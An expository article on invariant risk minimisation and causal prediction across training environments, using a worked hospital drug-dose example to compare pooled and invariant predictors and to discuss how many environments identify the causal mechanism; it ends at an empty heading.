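# Learning Invariant Causal Mechanisms from Multiple Training Environments, and How Sample Size Affects the Robustness Gain

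## Environments, causes and spurious correlations

A model learned from data has guarantees only for new data from the same source. Invariant learning deals with the case where the source changes. It uses data from several environments, which are sources that each have their own distribution, such as hospitals, experimental conditions, camera sites, countries or successive time periods. The methods try to identify which relationships between the inputs and the target (the quantity to predict) hold in every environment, and to predict from those rather than from relationships that hold only in some.

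The usual alternative is pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which combines all the training data and picks the model with the smallest average error. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, explain why it works so well when nothing changes. If every example comes independently from one fixed distribution, then with high probability the error on future examples exceeds the training error by at most a margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the flexibility of the model. Without a fixed distribution, they write, "all bets are off". With ten times as many patients from the same two hospitals, ERM will estimate the average pattern in those hospitals more precisely, but that pattern may still be wrong for a third hospital.

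*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the field's standard illustration, a thought experiment about telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand on green pasture and most camels on sand, so a neural network can reach a low training error by separating green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one and 90% in the other. Even this small difference is enough to distinguish the background from the animal's shape, because the link between pasture and cow changes from country to country, while shape goes with the label in both. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that its correlation with the target changes from one environment to another. Pooled training does not discourage using the background, because it lowers the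 average error in both countries.

The cow classifier is hypothetical, although Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, describe it as a network that another group trained. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, only printed a few photographs of cows with labels from a commercial tagging service. For their experiment, they used pictures from camera traps, which fire when an animal passes. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest and tested it at those sites and nine others. It misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures from the familiar sites and 41.04% from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double, so the surrounding scenery does not fully explain the gap. That network is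 long obsolete, but *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) still lists poor performance outside the training distribution among the weaknesses of large language models, though on evidence from 2023.

Researchers commonly shuffle a dataset before splitting it into training and test portions, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling destroys the information that invariant learning needs. The makers of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers evenly across both portions, which removed the evidence of what stays the same from writer to writer. Invariant learning on data from several hospitals would likewise need a record of which hospital each row came from.

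### Causes and interventions

A structural causal model has one assignment for each variable in a system. The assignment computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The direct causes of the target are its causal parents. An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the rest unchanged, for instance by holding a variable at zero. Each intervention gives the variables a new joint distribution and so creates a new environment.

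Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate what this adds to ordinary statistics with a toy example of two genes that correlate equally well with a trait. Gene A causes the trait. Gene B has no effect on it but shares a common cause with it, called a confounder. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait, but knocking out gene B does not change it. The correlations in the undisturbed system are the same for both genes, so they cannot show which gene causes the trait.

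Invariance follows from these definitions. Suppose the environments differ because other variables have been changed, while the target's own assignment has not. The target is then the same function of its parents and its noise in every environment, and the noise keeps the same distribution and remains independent of the parents. The distribution of the target given its parents is therefore the same in every environment, even if the distribution of the parents changes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a short proof for linear models. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the result for general functions and calls the proof trivial.

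Invariance across environments depends on the assumption that one assignment can change while the others stay the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states this as a general principle, describing a system's mechanisms as autonomous modules that "do not inform or influence each other". The assumption can be false for a particular dataset. If one hospital diagnoses by a different standard, for example, the target's own mechanism has changed, and even the relationship between the target and its causal parents will be different there. The set of parents must also be complete. Peters and colleagues note that invariance may fail if the analyst omits a direct cause or replaces it with a more remote one. Arjovsky and colleagues relax the invariance requirement by letting the amount of noise in the target vary between environments, provided that the target's average value given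 its parents does not.

### From autonomy to invariant risk minimisation

The idea is older than machine learning. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, started from an experience he thought every economist had shared, of finding a simple relation that fits the observed series very well and then breaks down on new data. He gave the example of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road will give an accurate formula linking the position of the gas pedal to the top speed. The formula is good enough for driving, but it fails as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction survive such changes because they describe some parts of the mechanism irrespective of what happens in the others. Haavelmo called relations of this kind autonomous, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch, and he treated autonomy as a matter of degree.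 The wider the class of possible structures in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. He called a relation that comes from combining several others confluent. It is never more autonomous than the relations behind it, and usually less.

In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) traces the modern mathematics of causation to Haavelmo's work and credits him with first recognising that economic models could guide policy. But Haavelmo offered no procedure for finding autonomous relations. He thought finding them was "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

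For seventy years, researchers reasoned from known causes to invariance. According to Bühlmann, nobody seriously considered inferring causes from invariance until he and his co-authors did. Peters and colleagues proposed taking data from several environments, finding every subset of the input variables whose relationship with the target is statistically the same in every environment, and inferring the causes from those subsets. The set of true causal parents is one of these subsets with a probability that the analyst can set in advance. The analyst must know that the environments did not change the target's own mechanism, but need not know which variables they did change.

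This approach works on variables that are individually meaningful, such as the activity of a gene. It doesn't help with pixels, since one pixel isn't thought to cause another, and Arjovsky and colleagues add that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead trains a representation of the input on which the same final predictor is optimal in every training environment. Lopez-Paz, one of the four authors, has since turned the idea into a general maxim in his 2026 book, which *Against All Likelihood* quotes: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations."

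The same author concedes that the evidence for IRM over pooled training "was limited". He also names the main argument against the programme, the scaling hypothesis: with enough data, the training set would cover every correlation under every environment, and the model would need no explicit principle of invariance. He replies that new environments keep appearing. The disagreement is partly about what "more data" means, and a small example shows why the meaning matters.

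### A worked example

The example has two inputs and is a close relative of one in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The input X1 is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The target and the second input follow from it:

Y = X1 + u

X2 = a·Y + v

Here u and v are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1, and a is a number that depends on the environment. X1 is the only causal parent of Y. X2 is an anti-causal feature, meaning an effect of the target. For example, let Y be the severity of an illness, X1 an exposure that causes it, and X2 the dose of a drug that staff give in response. The biology is the same at every hospital, but the prescribing policy a varies. Two training hospitals, with a = 1 and a = 2, supply equal amounts of data. The test hospital withholds the drug from its sickest patients and has a = −1.

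Take any linear predictor b1·X1 + b2·X2. Substituting the two equations into its error gives

Y − b1·X1 − b2·X2 = (1 − b1 − a·b2)·X1 + (1 − a·b2)·u − b2·v

The three terms on the right are independent, and X1, u and v all have variance 1, so the mean squared error in an environment is the sum of the squared coefficients:

error(a) = (1 − b1 − a·b2)² + (1 − a·b2)² + b2²

Pooled training minimises the average of error(1) and error(2). Setting the derivatives of that average to zero gives two equations:

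b1 + 1.5·b2 = 1

1.5·b1 + 6·b2 = 3

Their solution is b1 = b2 = 0.4. With these values, the error is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.56 in the first training hospital, 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.24 in the second, and 1 + 1.96 + 0.16 = 3.12 in the test hospital. The predictor X1 (b1 = 1, b2 = 0) has error 1 whatever the value of a, because u is the only part of the target it leaves out. It is an invariant predictor, meaning it uses a feature whose relationship with the target is the same in every environment.

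| Environment | Pooled: 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X2 | Invariant: X1 | Best linear predictor for that environment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (training) | 0.56 | 1 | 0.50 |
| a = 2 (training) | 0.24 | 1 | 0.20 |
| a = 0 | 1.52 | 1 | 1 |
| a = −1 (test) | 3.12 | 1 | 0.50 |

X2 improves prediction in its own environment because it carries information about u, the part of the illness that the exposure doesn't explain. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023) describe this as the general pattern in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*. A spurious variable correlates with whatever the true causes leave unexplained, so including it lowers the error in its own environment, but the correlation may weaken or reverse in others. The last column of the table comes from refitting both coefficients in each environment, which gives b1 = 1/(1 + a²) and b2 = a/(1 + a²). Both contain a, so once the drug is in the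 model, even the weight on the true cause depends on the prescribing policy. This is a confluent relation in Haavelmo's sense, meaning that it combines two mechanisms and fails when either one changes.

Dropping X2 raises the average error in the training hospitals from 0.40 to 1 but lowers the error in the test hospital by 2.12. This reduction is the robustness gain, defined as the error of pooled training minus the error of invariance training, both measured in an environment not used for training. The gain depends heavily on where the model is used. The pooled predictor's error is 0.24 + 0.32·(a − 2)², which is below the invariant predictor's error of 1 for every a between about 0.46 and 3.54. The pooled model is therefore more accurate for any new hospital in that range, which is much wider than the gap between the two training hospitals. If some future patients come from hospitals like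 the training ones and the rest from hospitals like the test one, the invariant predictor has the lower average error only when more than about 22% of patients come from hospitals like the test one.

Averages of this sort require an estimate of how often each environment will occur. The theory usually avoids this by judging a predictor by its worst-case error, the largest error it makes in any possible environment. If a can be any number, every predictor that puts weight on X2 has an unlimited worst-case error, because its error grows with the square of a. Among predictors that ignore X2, the best is X1 itself. A much milder condition, that a = 0 is possible, is enough to show that no predictor can have a lower worst-case error than X1. In that environment the drug dose is pure noise, and no predictor can get an error below 1. Ahuja and colleagues base their general result on a similar assumption,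 that in at least one possible environment the invariant features contain all the information the inputs have about the target. If a is between 1 and 3 in every hospital that will ever use the model, this assumption fails. The worst-case argument for leaving out X2 then fails too, because the pooled predictor's error never exceeds 0.56 in that range.

A method has to select for low error as well as invariance. Predicting 0 for every patient is invariant here, but its error is 2 in every environment.

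The example also bears on the scaling hypothesis. More patients from the same two hospitals bring the pooled coefficients closer to 0.4 and 0.4, and the test error closer to 3.12. Adding a third hospital with a = −1 to the pool, in equal proportion, moves the coefficients to about 0.90 and 0.15, and the error in that hospital falls to 1.4. If a averaged zero across the pool, the regression would predict with exactly X1, without any invariance method. More data can therefore make the model robust if it comes from environments whose spurious correlations offset one another, but more data from the same environments helps very little.

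### The decisions to make

Anyone with data from several environments first has to judge what kind of change to expect. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the target's dependence on all of them stays the same. Ahuja and colleagues prove that pooled training and IRM then reach the same solution with similar amounts of data. In the models they study with confounders or anti-causal features, pooled training remains biased even with infinite data.

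The training environments may also be too similar. If a had been 1 in both hospitals, the predictor 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 would have looked just as stable as X1 and had half the error. A causal mechanism is identifiable if unlimited data from each training environment would determine it uniquely. Identifiability depends on environment diversity, which is how strongly and in how many directions the spurious correlations differ between environments.

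The choice of method depends largely on the inputs. Testing subsets suits a modest number of measured variables, and a penalty on a neural network suits images and other raw data.

All the errors in the table are population errors, which assume coefficients estimated from unlimited data. With a finite sample, an invariance method must detect through the noise that a is 1 in one hospital and 2 in the other before there is evidence for excluding X2. The method's sample complexity is the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy with a given probability. With fewer samples, it may achieve little of the possible gain of 2.12, or may do worse than pooling.

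On a random held-out portion of the pooled data, the pooled predictor would have an error of 0.40 and X1 an error of 1, so choosing the model with the lower error would select the one that fails in the test hospital. Holding out a whole hospital leads to the same choice in this example. Least squares trained on the first hospital alone has an error of 0.50 in the second, and trained on the second alone it has an error of 0.68 in the first, both lower than the error of X1. Only a hospital with a very different prescribing policy would reveal the problem.

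## Deciding whether the expected shift calls for an invariant model

Training for invariance is worthwhile only if pooled training would learn the wrong relationship. Whether it would depends on why inputs other than the target's causal parents correlate with the target. Ahuja and colleagues distinguish three cases, using the example of a picture with the animal's shape X1, the background colour X2 and the label Y. Under covariate shift, the colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known. With a confounder, an unobserved variable affects both the colour and the label. In the anti-causal case, the label affects the colour.

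### Three kinds of shift

The hospital example can represent all three. Exposure X1 still causes severity, Y = X1 + u, and the two training hospitals still have a = 1 and a = 2, so only the origin of X2 changes. For covariate shift, X2 is a questionnaire score that reflects exposure, and each hospital uses a different questionnaire. For the confounder, u is the patient's unrecorded frailty, and X2 is the number of earlier clinic visits, which depends on frailty. For the anti-causal version, X2 is the drug dose, as before.

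| Shift | Origin of X2 | Pooled training with unlimited data | Its error at a = −1 | Error of X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | a·X1 + v | X1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confounder | a·u + v | X1 + 0.43·X2 | 2.22 | 1 |
| Anti-causal feature | a·Y + v | 0.4·X1 + 0.4·X2 | 3.12 | 1 |

The questionnaire score is a spurious feature, but it adds nothing once the model has X1, so pooled training ignores it and reaches the robust solution without an invariance penalty. Ahuja and colleagues prove this for models flexible enough to contain the true function, provided that every environment covers the same range of inputs. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship fails the first condition, and its fit would still depend on where most of the training patients lie.

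In the other two cases, pooled training does not reach the robust solution. The confounder leaves the weight on exposure correct but adds a harmful weight on clinic visits. The drug dose distorts both weights because it depends on both exposure and u.

More data does not remove this bias, because X2 still correlates with u. The covariance between u and X2 is zero for the questionnaire. For clinic visits and drug dose it is a, which averages 1.5 over the training hospitals. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues show that pooled training finds the invariant solution only if the environments' covariances, weighted by each environment's share of the data, sum to zero. If at least one covariance is nonzero, randomly drawn shares satisfy this condition with probability zero.

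The bias from pooled training can still be small. Suppose 60% of patients come from a hospital with a = 1 and 40% from one with a = −1. Pooled training in the confounded example then puts a weight of only 0.1 on clinic visits and has an error of 1.22 in the second hospital. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' confounded simulations, the bias was so slight that pooled training and IRM performed about equally well.

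### When the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error

Ahuja and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives two conditions under which no predictor has a lower worst-case squared error than the invariant predictor, m(Φ(X)). First, there must be features of the input, Φ(X), for which the mean of Y given Φ(X) is the same function m in every possible environment, and the variance of Y given Φ(X) is the same constant. Second, in at least one possible environment, the rest of the input must carry no further information about Y.

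The proof generalizes the earlier argument about a hospital with a = 0. The error of m(Φ(X)) equals the constant variance in every environment, and no predictor can have a lower error in an environment where Φ(X) carries all the information.

The result can fail without the assumption of equal variance. Suppose there are only two possible hospitals, one with a = 0 and noise variance 1, and the other with a = 2 and noise variance 2. The predictor X1 does worst in the second, where the drug dose is informative, so putting a little weight on the dose lowers the worst-case error. For classification with logarithmic loss, Ahuja and colleagues let the noise level vary, but they require the environment where the invariant features suffice to be among the noisiest.

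### What discarding spurious features costs

A guarantee about the worst environment matters little to someone who expects ordinary ones. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with pictures of cows and camels in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one training environment and 70% in the other. An invariant model ignores the background because the match rate differs between environments. That is the right choice if the rate falls to 0%, but a model that uses the background can be more accurate wherever the rate stays above 50%. The pooled model in the drug example is likewise more accurate over a wide range of prescribing policies.

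The worst-case argument also assumes that the invariant features are in the data. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study what happens when a causal parent is missing. In their running example, the target is Y = C1 + C2 + noise, where C1 is unobserved, and the analyst observes C2 and X = C1 − C2 + noise. X does not cause Y, but it is a proxy for C1 because it carries some of the same information. C1, C2 and the noise terms each start with variance 1. With unlimited, undisturbed training data, the model with C2 alone has an error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5.

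Whether X still helps depends on which variable changes. If the mean of C1 shifts, the models with and without X both get worse, but the one without X gets worse by more. Extra variation in C2 does not change how the two compare. Extra noise in X makes it less useful, and once its noise variance rises from 1 to above 3, the model without X does better. If the mean of C1 differs between training environments, an invariance method may predict only a constant, because no subset of the observed variables has a stable relationship with Y.

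### Adapting to the new environment

Zuo and Wang address this problem by choosing the inputs separately for each environment. Their method first fits one model to the pooled training data for each candidate subset of inputs. It then computes summary statistics of each training environment's inputs, such as means, standard deviations and correlations, and learns a rule that links those statistics to the subset with the lowest error. In a new environment, it computes the same statistics from unlabelled inputs and applies the rule to choose a subset.

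A test of the method used 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., to predict a transformed rental count from four weather measurements. Each of the 730 days was an environment, and each of five blocks of 146 consecutive days was held out in turn.

| Method | Mean squared error on held-out days |
|---|---|
| Regression with every coefficient depending on the day's statistics | 30.37 |
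| Environment-adaptive choice of inputs | 33.78 |
| Pooled least squares | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction (the subset search of Peters and colleagues) | 47.44 |

The subset search found no usable input in any of the five rounds and predicted a constant. The adaptive choice beat pooling by about 4%, and letting all the coefficients adapt did even better. On census data, with 51 environments (US states and Puerto Rico) and log income as the target, the gains nearly disappeared. The adaptive method's error was 0.6140 and that of pooled least squares was 0.6165, a difference well within the variation between test folds. Full adaptation is also risky. When it used fixed summary statistics instead of learned ones, its census error rose to 1.1792, mainly because Alaska was far outside the range of the training states.

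Unlabelled inputs help only if harmful changes alter their distribution in a recognisable way. In the drug example they do, because the covariance between exposure and dose equals a. Someone who knew the two equations could measure a = −1 in the test hospital before seeing any outcomes, and use the best predictor for that hospital, which has half the error of X1. Zuo and Wang give a case where this is impossible. Extra variation in the hidden cause C1 and extra noise in the proxy X change the distribution of the observed inputs in the same way, but the first makes X more useful and the second makes it less useful, so no rule based on unlabelled inputs can be right in both cases.

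When the target's own mechanism varies, there may be no useful invariant relationship to find. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study classification problems where the best label for the same input depends on the environment. In their example, people rate the sentiment of sentences, and each rater is an environment. They prove that the best classifier that sees both the input and some facts about the environment has an error at least γε/2 lower than the best classifier that sees only the input. Here γ is a lower bound on the informed classifier's margin, the gap in probability between its most likely label and the runner-up, and ε is the probability that two sets of facts, drawn independently for the same input, lead to different best labels. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, the informed classifier's error is at least 10 percentage points lower.

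In their main experiment, they trained the language model BERT on 59,235 sentences rated by 1,481 people on a five-point scale, and tested it on 1,419 sentences rated by 878 people. Raters disagreed about 40% of the time. Pooled training reached 49.1% accuracy and IRM 48.1%, while pooled training with the rater's demographic profile added to the text reached 90.5%. That gain is far larger than any in their other experiments. On Amazon reviews, where all the test reviewers were new, adding 20 unlabelled reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, with a standard error of about one point on the lower figure. The low IRM score is easier to interpret than the jump to 90.5%, because removing unstable features from the sentence does not reconcile raters if they apply different standards.

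Zhu and colleagues also point out that such information is worthless in the limit when one function of the input gives the best label in every environment. They expected this to be true of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. On PACS, a text description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small image model (DINOv2) but made no difference with a large one (CLIP), which scored 98.6% with or without it.

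### Between the pooled and the invariant solution

An analyst who expects moderate change and has no information about the new environment can choose a solution between the two extremes. Several estimators have a setting, again conventionally called γ, that moves the solution gradually away from the pooled one.

*Anchor regression* (2018) uses a variable called an anchor, which can be the environment label. The method splits the squared error into the part the anchor can predict and the rest, then multiplies the predictable part by γ. When γ = 1, this is ordinary pooled least squares. With environment labels as anchors, a large γ pushes the average signed error towards zero in each environment, which protects against shifts in the variables' averages but not against every kind of shift. In the drug example, all the variables average zero at both hospitals, so anchor regression gives the pooled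 solution for any γ.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) uses variances and covariances as well as averages. Its estimator has a closed form for two training environments and requires only that the variances be finite. For each γ, the estimator minimises the largest error over a defined set of environments. A larger γ extends this set in the directions in which the two training environments differ. As γ grows, the solution approaches the coefficients at which a small change would affect the error equally in both training environments.

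That limit need not be causal. In the drug example it is 2·X1, which has an error of 2 in every hospital, so it is stable but no better than predicting zero for everyone. Berarducci and colleagues require the covariance between the inputs and the noise in the target to be the same in both environments. That condition fails here because the covariance for the drug dose is a, which differs between hospitals. If the hospitals had shared one prescribing policy and differed only in the amount of unrelated variation in the dose, the limit would have been X1. Berarducci and colleagues also distinguish stable prediction from causal interpretation.

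The estimator of Gu and colleagues does end at X1 in the drug example. It minimises

average squared error / 2 + γ · (w1·|b1| + w2·|b2| + …)

where each weight w measures how much the relationship between that input and the target varies across the training environments. In the simplest version, the weights come from regressions on one input at a time. Regressing severity on exposure alone gives a coefficient of 1 at both hospitals, so exposure has a weight of zero and escapes the penalty. Regressing it on the dose alone gives 2/3 at one hospital and 4/9 at the other, so the dose has a positive weight. As γ increases, the coefficient on the dose falls steadily from 0.4 to 0 while the coefficient on exposure rises from 0.4 to 1.

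Halfway along the path, the predictor is 0.7·X1 + 0.2·X2. Its average error is 0.55 at the training hospitals and 1.73 at the test hospital, compared with 0.40 and 3.12 for pooled training. The first half of the path therefore raises training error by 0.15 and lowers test error by 1.39, while the second half raises training error by another 0.45 and lowers test error by only 0.73.

One-input regressions can mislead when the true causes correlate with one another. The general version therefore computes each weight from small groups of inputs, up to a size the analyst chooses. It recovers the causal solution if γ is large enough, the environments differ enough, and every causal parent belongs to at least one such group whose coefficients are stable. Even without that last condition, the estimator minimises a worst-case criterion (squared error relative to predicting zero) that allows more change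 in the inputs that varied more during training.

Gu and colleagues tested their estimator on daily returns of two property stocks. They trained on two 100-day periods, chose the settings on the following 200 days and tested on four later 100-day periods. They scored each method by R², the share of variation it explains, in its worst test period. Their estimator scored 0.131 for American Tower, against −0.199 for anchor regression, and 0.048 for Simon Property Group, against −0.018. A negative value means that predicting zero would have been better. On climate records from 1950 and 2000, tested on 2020, their estimator had the lowest error for all four quantities, but the margins were narrow. For air temperature, its error was 3.78, against 3.90 for anchor regression, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.24 across repeated subsamples. These gains were modest and depended on having a later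 period on which to choose γ.

### Telling the cases apart

The origin of the labels is a good place to start. When people label photographs by looking at them, the picture determines the label. If the labellers follow the same standard, this relationship should be nearly the same everywhere. This is close to covariate shift, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest it as one reason IRM has shown little advantage on common image benchmarks. If labellers in different places follow different standards, as Zhu and colleagues describe, information about the labellers is likely to be more useful than an invariance penalty.

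When the label records an event in the world, such as a death or a loan default, checking when and why each input entered the data can reveal anti-causal features. Candidates include anything that staff measured, prescribed or wrote down in response to the outcome or to early signs of it. Confounders are harder to spot because nobody recorded them. It helps to ask people who know the setting what else could affect both an input and the target, and whether that influence would be the same elsewhere. They may also know of important causes that are missing from the data. Deleting proxies for those causes may do more harm than good.

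The choice also depends on where the model will be used. If the correlation could plausibly vanish or reverse, as it could at a hospital that withholds a drug from its sickest patients, the worst-case argument for an invariant model is strong. If the correlation will only drift within or slightly beyond the range already seen, pooled training or a mild invariance penalty is probably the better choice. If a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new environment is available before any prediction is due, the model can be adapted to that environment.

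Ahuja and colleagues also propose a check that uses the data: fit an ordinary model in each environment and compare the predictions on the same inputs. They regard strong disagreement as a sign that the models rely on spurious correlations. In the drug example, the best model for the first hospital is 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 and for the second 0.2·X1 + 0.4·X2. For a patient with exposure 2 and no drug, they predict 1 and 0.4. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a gap like that rules out covariate shift, but it could equally come from different diagnostic standards or a missing cause. The comparison also needs inputs that both environments contain. Models trained on photographs of birds and on sketches of birds may disagree only because each is extrapolating to images unlike those it was trained on. Agreement is even weaker evidence, since the hospitals may share a prescribing policy.

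## Checking whether the training environments can identify the causal mechanism

Even when the expected shift calls for an invariant model, the training environments may not contain enough information to find it. In that case, data from more patients at the same hospitals cannot make up for this.

In the drug example, the two prescribing policies, a = 1 and a = 2, do not differ enough for IRM to expose the dose as spurious. Exposure, X1, passes IRM's test because its best coefficient is 1 in both training hospitals. But IRM can also combine inputs, and the difference X2 − X1 passes too, with a coefficient of 0.5.

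| Hospital | X2 − X1 | Best coefficient | Error of 0.5·(X2 − X1) | Error of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (training) | u + v | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| a = 2 (training) | X1 + 2u + v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a = −1 (test) | −2·X1 − u + v | −0.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

Both predictors have an average training error of 1, so IRM's criterion cannot separate them. If the second hospital supplied slightly more than half the data, the criterion would select the wrong predictor, which does worse in the test hospital than pooled training (6.5 against 3.12). A third training hospital with any other policy would rule out the wrong predictor.

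### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues give a sufficient condition for linear models, which requires the environments to be in general position, meaning that none is redundant by coincidence. A model with d inputs and a representation with r independent features needs roughly d − r + d/r such environments. With two inputs and one feature, as in the drug example, that is three. For photographs, where d is the number of pixels, the count is impractically large.

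*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives a simpler count of the environments needed for classification. In its model, a label of +1 or −1 generates two groups of normally distributed features. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the mean and variance of the spurious features depend on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of both groups. If the mixture is linear and the training environments outnumber the spurious dimensions, every useful solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. With fewer environments and linearly independent spurious means, some solution uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower error than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects the wrong solution even with infinite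 data.

The proof works by counting equations. The best weight on a normally distributed feature is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. A combination of spurious features therefore passes IRM's test if this ratio is the same in all E training environments, which gives E equations. The combination has one free weight per spurious dimension, so it can satisfy them all if E is at most the number of spurious dimensions. With far fewer environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can even outperform the invariant one in training.

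Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have many more spurious dimensions than environments, and they show that IRM can fail with nonlinear models unless the training environments nearly cover the possible ones. Their linear result is less discouraging when the spurious signal is simple, because two environments outnumber a single spurious dimension, such as the colour of a digit. But they derived that result for their own model, and having more environments than spurious dimensions isn't sufficient in general. In the drug example, which has two hospitals and one spurious dimension, X2 − X1 still passes.

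### When two environments are enough

Two environments can be enough if the method chooses among measured variables instead of arbitrary combinations of them. Fan and colleagues call a variable spurious if its covariance with the noise in the target, averaged over the environments, is not zero. They require that, for every set of inputs containing a spurious variable, the best linear model on that set has different coefficients in at least two environments.

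The drug example meets this condition because the coefficients differ between the two hospitals, whether we use dose alone or exposure and dose together. The combination X2 − X1 is not a problem here, because the test on {X1, X2} allows a separate pair of coefficients for each hospital.

However, different policies are not always enough. If the second hospital had a = 0.5 instead of 2, regressing severity on dose alone would give a coefficient of 2/3 in both hospitals, and its average error would be 1, the same as for exposure. Fan and colleagues give an equivalent example. Because their model allows the noise in the target to vary between environments, no amount of data could show which of the two variables is the cause. They describe their condition as close to the weakest possible, because if it fails for normally distributed data, some set of variables that includes a non-causal one has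 the same regression in every environment.

The stronger the spurious correlation, the further apart the environments must be. In Fan and colleagues' example, the difficulty grows with the ratio |s1 + s2| / |s1 − s2|, where s1 and s2 play the role of the two prescribing policies. For cows and camels, we can measure the strength of the correlation as the percentage of matching backgrounds minus 50. Match rates of 90% and 60% then give a ratio of (40 + 10)/(40 − 10), or about 1.7. Rates of 53% and 51% give 2, which is nearly as good even though they are only two points apart. Rates of 90% and 89% give 79, and Fan and colleagues expect that case to need much more data.

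### Variation in every spurious direction

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a model that extends the drug example to many features. The input has d features, of which k are invariant. Each of the other d − k features equals a coefficient times the target, plus noise, and each environment has its own list of coefficients. If the differences between these lists span all d − k dimensions, the invariant features are identifiable, apart from coincidental cancellations. E lists have at most E − 1 independent differences, so this condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. If all the lists are the same, the environments have identical distributions and identification fails at any sample size.

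Even with enough environments, the differences between them may not span every dimension. Suppose staff give two drugs in response to severity, and the coefficients of the doses on severity in the three training hospitals are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Three hospitals are the minimum for d = 3 and k = 1. Each dose's correlation with severity varies widely across the hospitals, and it changes sign for the first drug. But the second coefficient is always one higher than the first, so the second dose minus the first equals severity plus noise in every hospital. A model that combines this difference with exposure has an error of 0.67 in all three, compared with 1 for exposure alone, so it appears perfectly invariant. In a new hospital with coefficients (1, 0), its error is 2.44. If that hospital had replaced the third in the training set, the condition would have held.

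The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 20 inputs, four of them invariant, it calls for 17 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition also calls for 17, and Arjovsky and colleagues' calls for about 21. Zhou and colleagues used only four environments in simulations of that size. Their method found 20% of the invariant features, the same as random guessing, when the environments differed little, and all of them when the differences were six times as large. Picking features from a list is easier than finding an arbitrary combination, which helps explain why so few environments were enough.

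Zhou and colleagues also define invariance more strictly than IRM does. They require the whole distribution of the target given the features, not just its average, to be the same in every environment. By this standard, two hospitals are enough in the original drug example, because the error of 0.5·(X2 − X1) is 1.5 in one and 0.5 in the other. But the standard would also reject the true cause if severity were harder to predict at one hospital.

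### Why several sets of variables can be invariant

Even in ideal environments, the causal parents are usually not the only invariant set. Suppose a patient's age affects severity only through exposure. Once exposure is known, age adds no information about severity, so exposure alone and exposure with age are both invariant.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves this for general distributions. Patel uses kernel methods, which represent the distribution of the target given a set of inputs as an operator between function spaces, without assuming a particular form for the relationship. A set is invariant if its operators are the same in every environment. When there are no hidden common causes and the target's own mechanism never changes, every set that contains all the target's parents and none of its descendants (direct or indirect effects) is invariant.

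The parents are the unique smallest invariant set if two further conditions hold. First, the distribution of the target given any set that contains a descendant must differ between at least two environments. Changing the mechanisms that lead from the target to its descendants usually ensures this. Second, the same must be true for any set that omits a parent, so the environments have to shift the parents as well.

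The drug example fails the second condition. Exposure and severity each have the same distribution in both training hospitals, so the empty set is invariant, and it is smaller than the set of parents. The subset search of Peters and colleagues reports only the variables common to all invariant sets, so here it would report none. Adding a training hospital whose patients had higher exposure would solve the problem. The failure matters less for prediction, because predicting from exposure gives a lower error than using no variables, and a method that also minimises error would choose exposure.

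Shifting a parent does not always help identify the mechanism. If the target's response levels off, a shift in one parent can push the target into the flat region, where changes in the other parents have little effect. Very large shifts can also leave the environments with too few shared input values to compare.

Patel checked the theory on eight simulated systems, each with eight inputs, three parents and five environments. The test still judged the set invariant in 92% to 100% of cases when a non-descendant was added to the parents. In a larger simulation, when the environments stopped shifting the parents, the overlap between the true parents and the variables common to all accepted sets fell from 0.41 to 0.03. The method then returned almost nothing, which is safer than returning the wrong variables.

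### Recovering the whole causal graph

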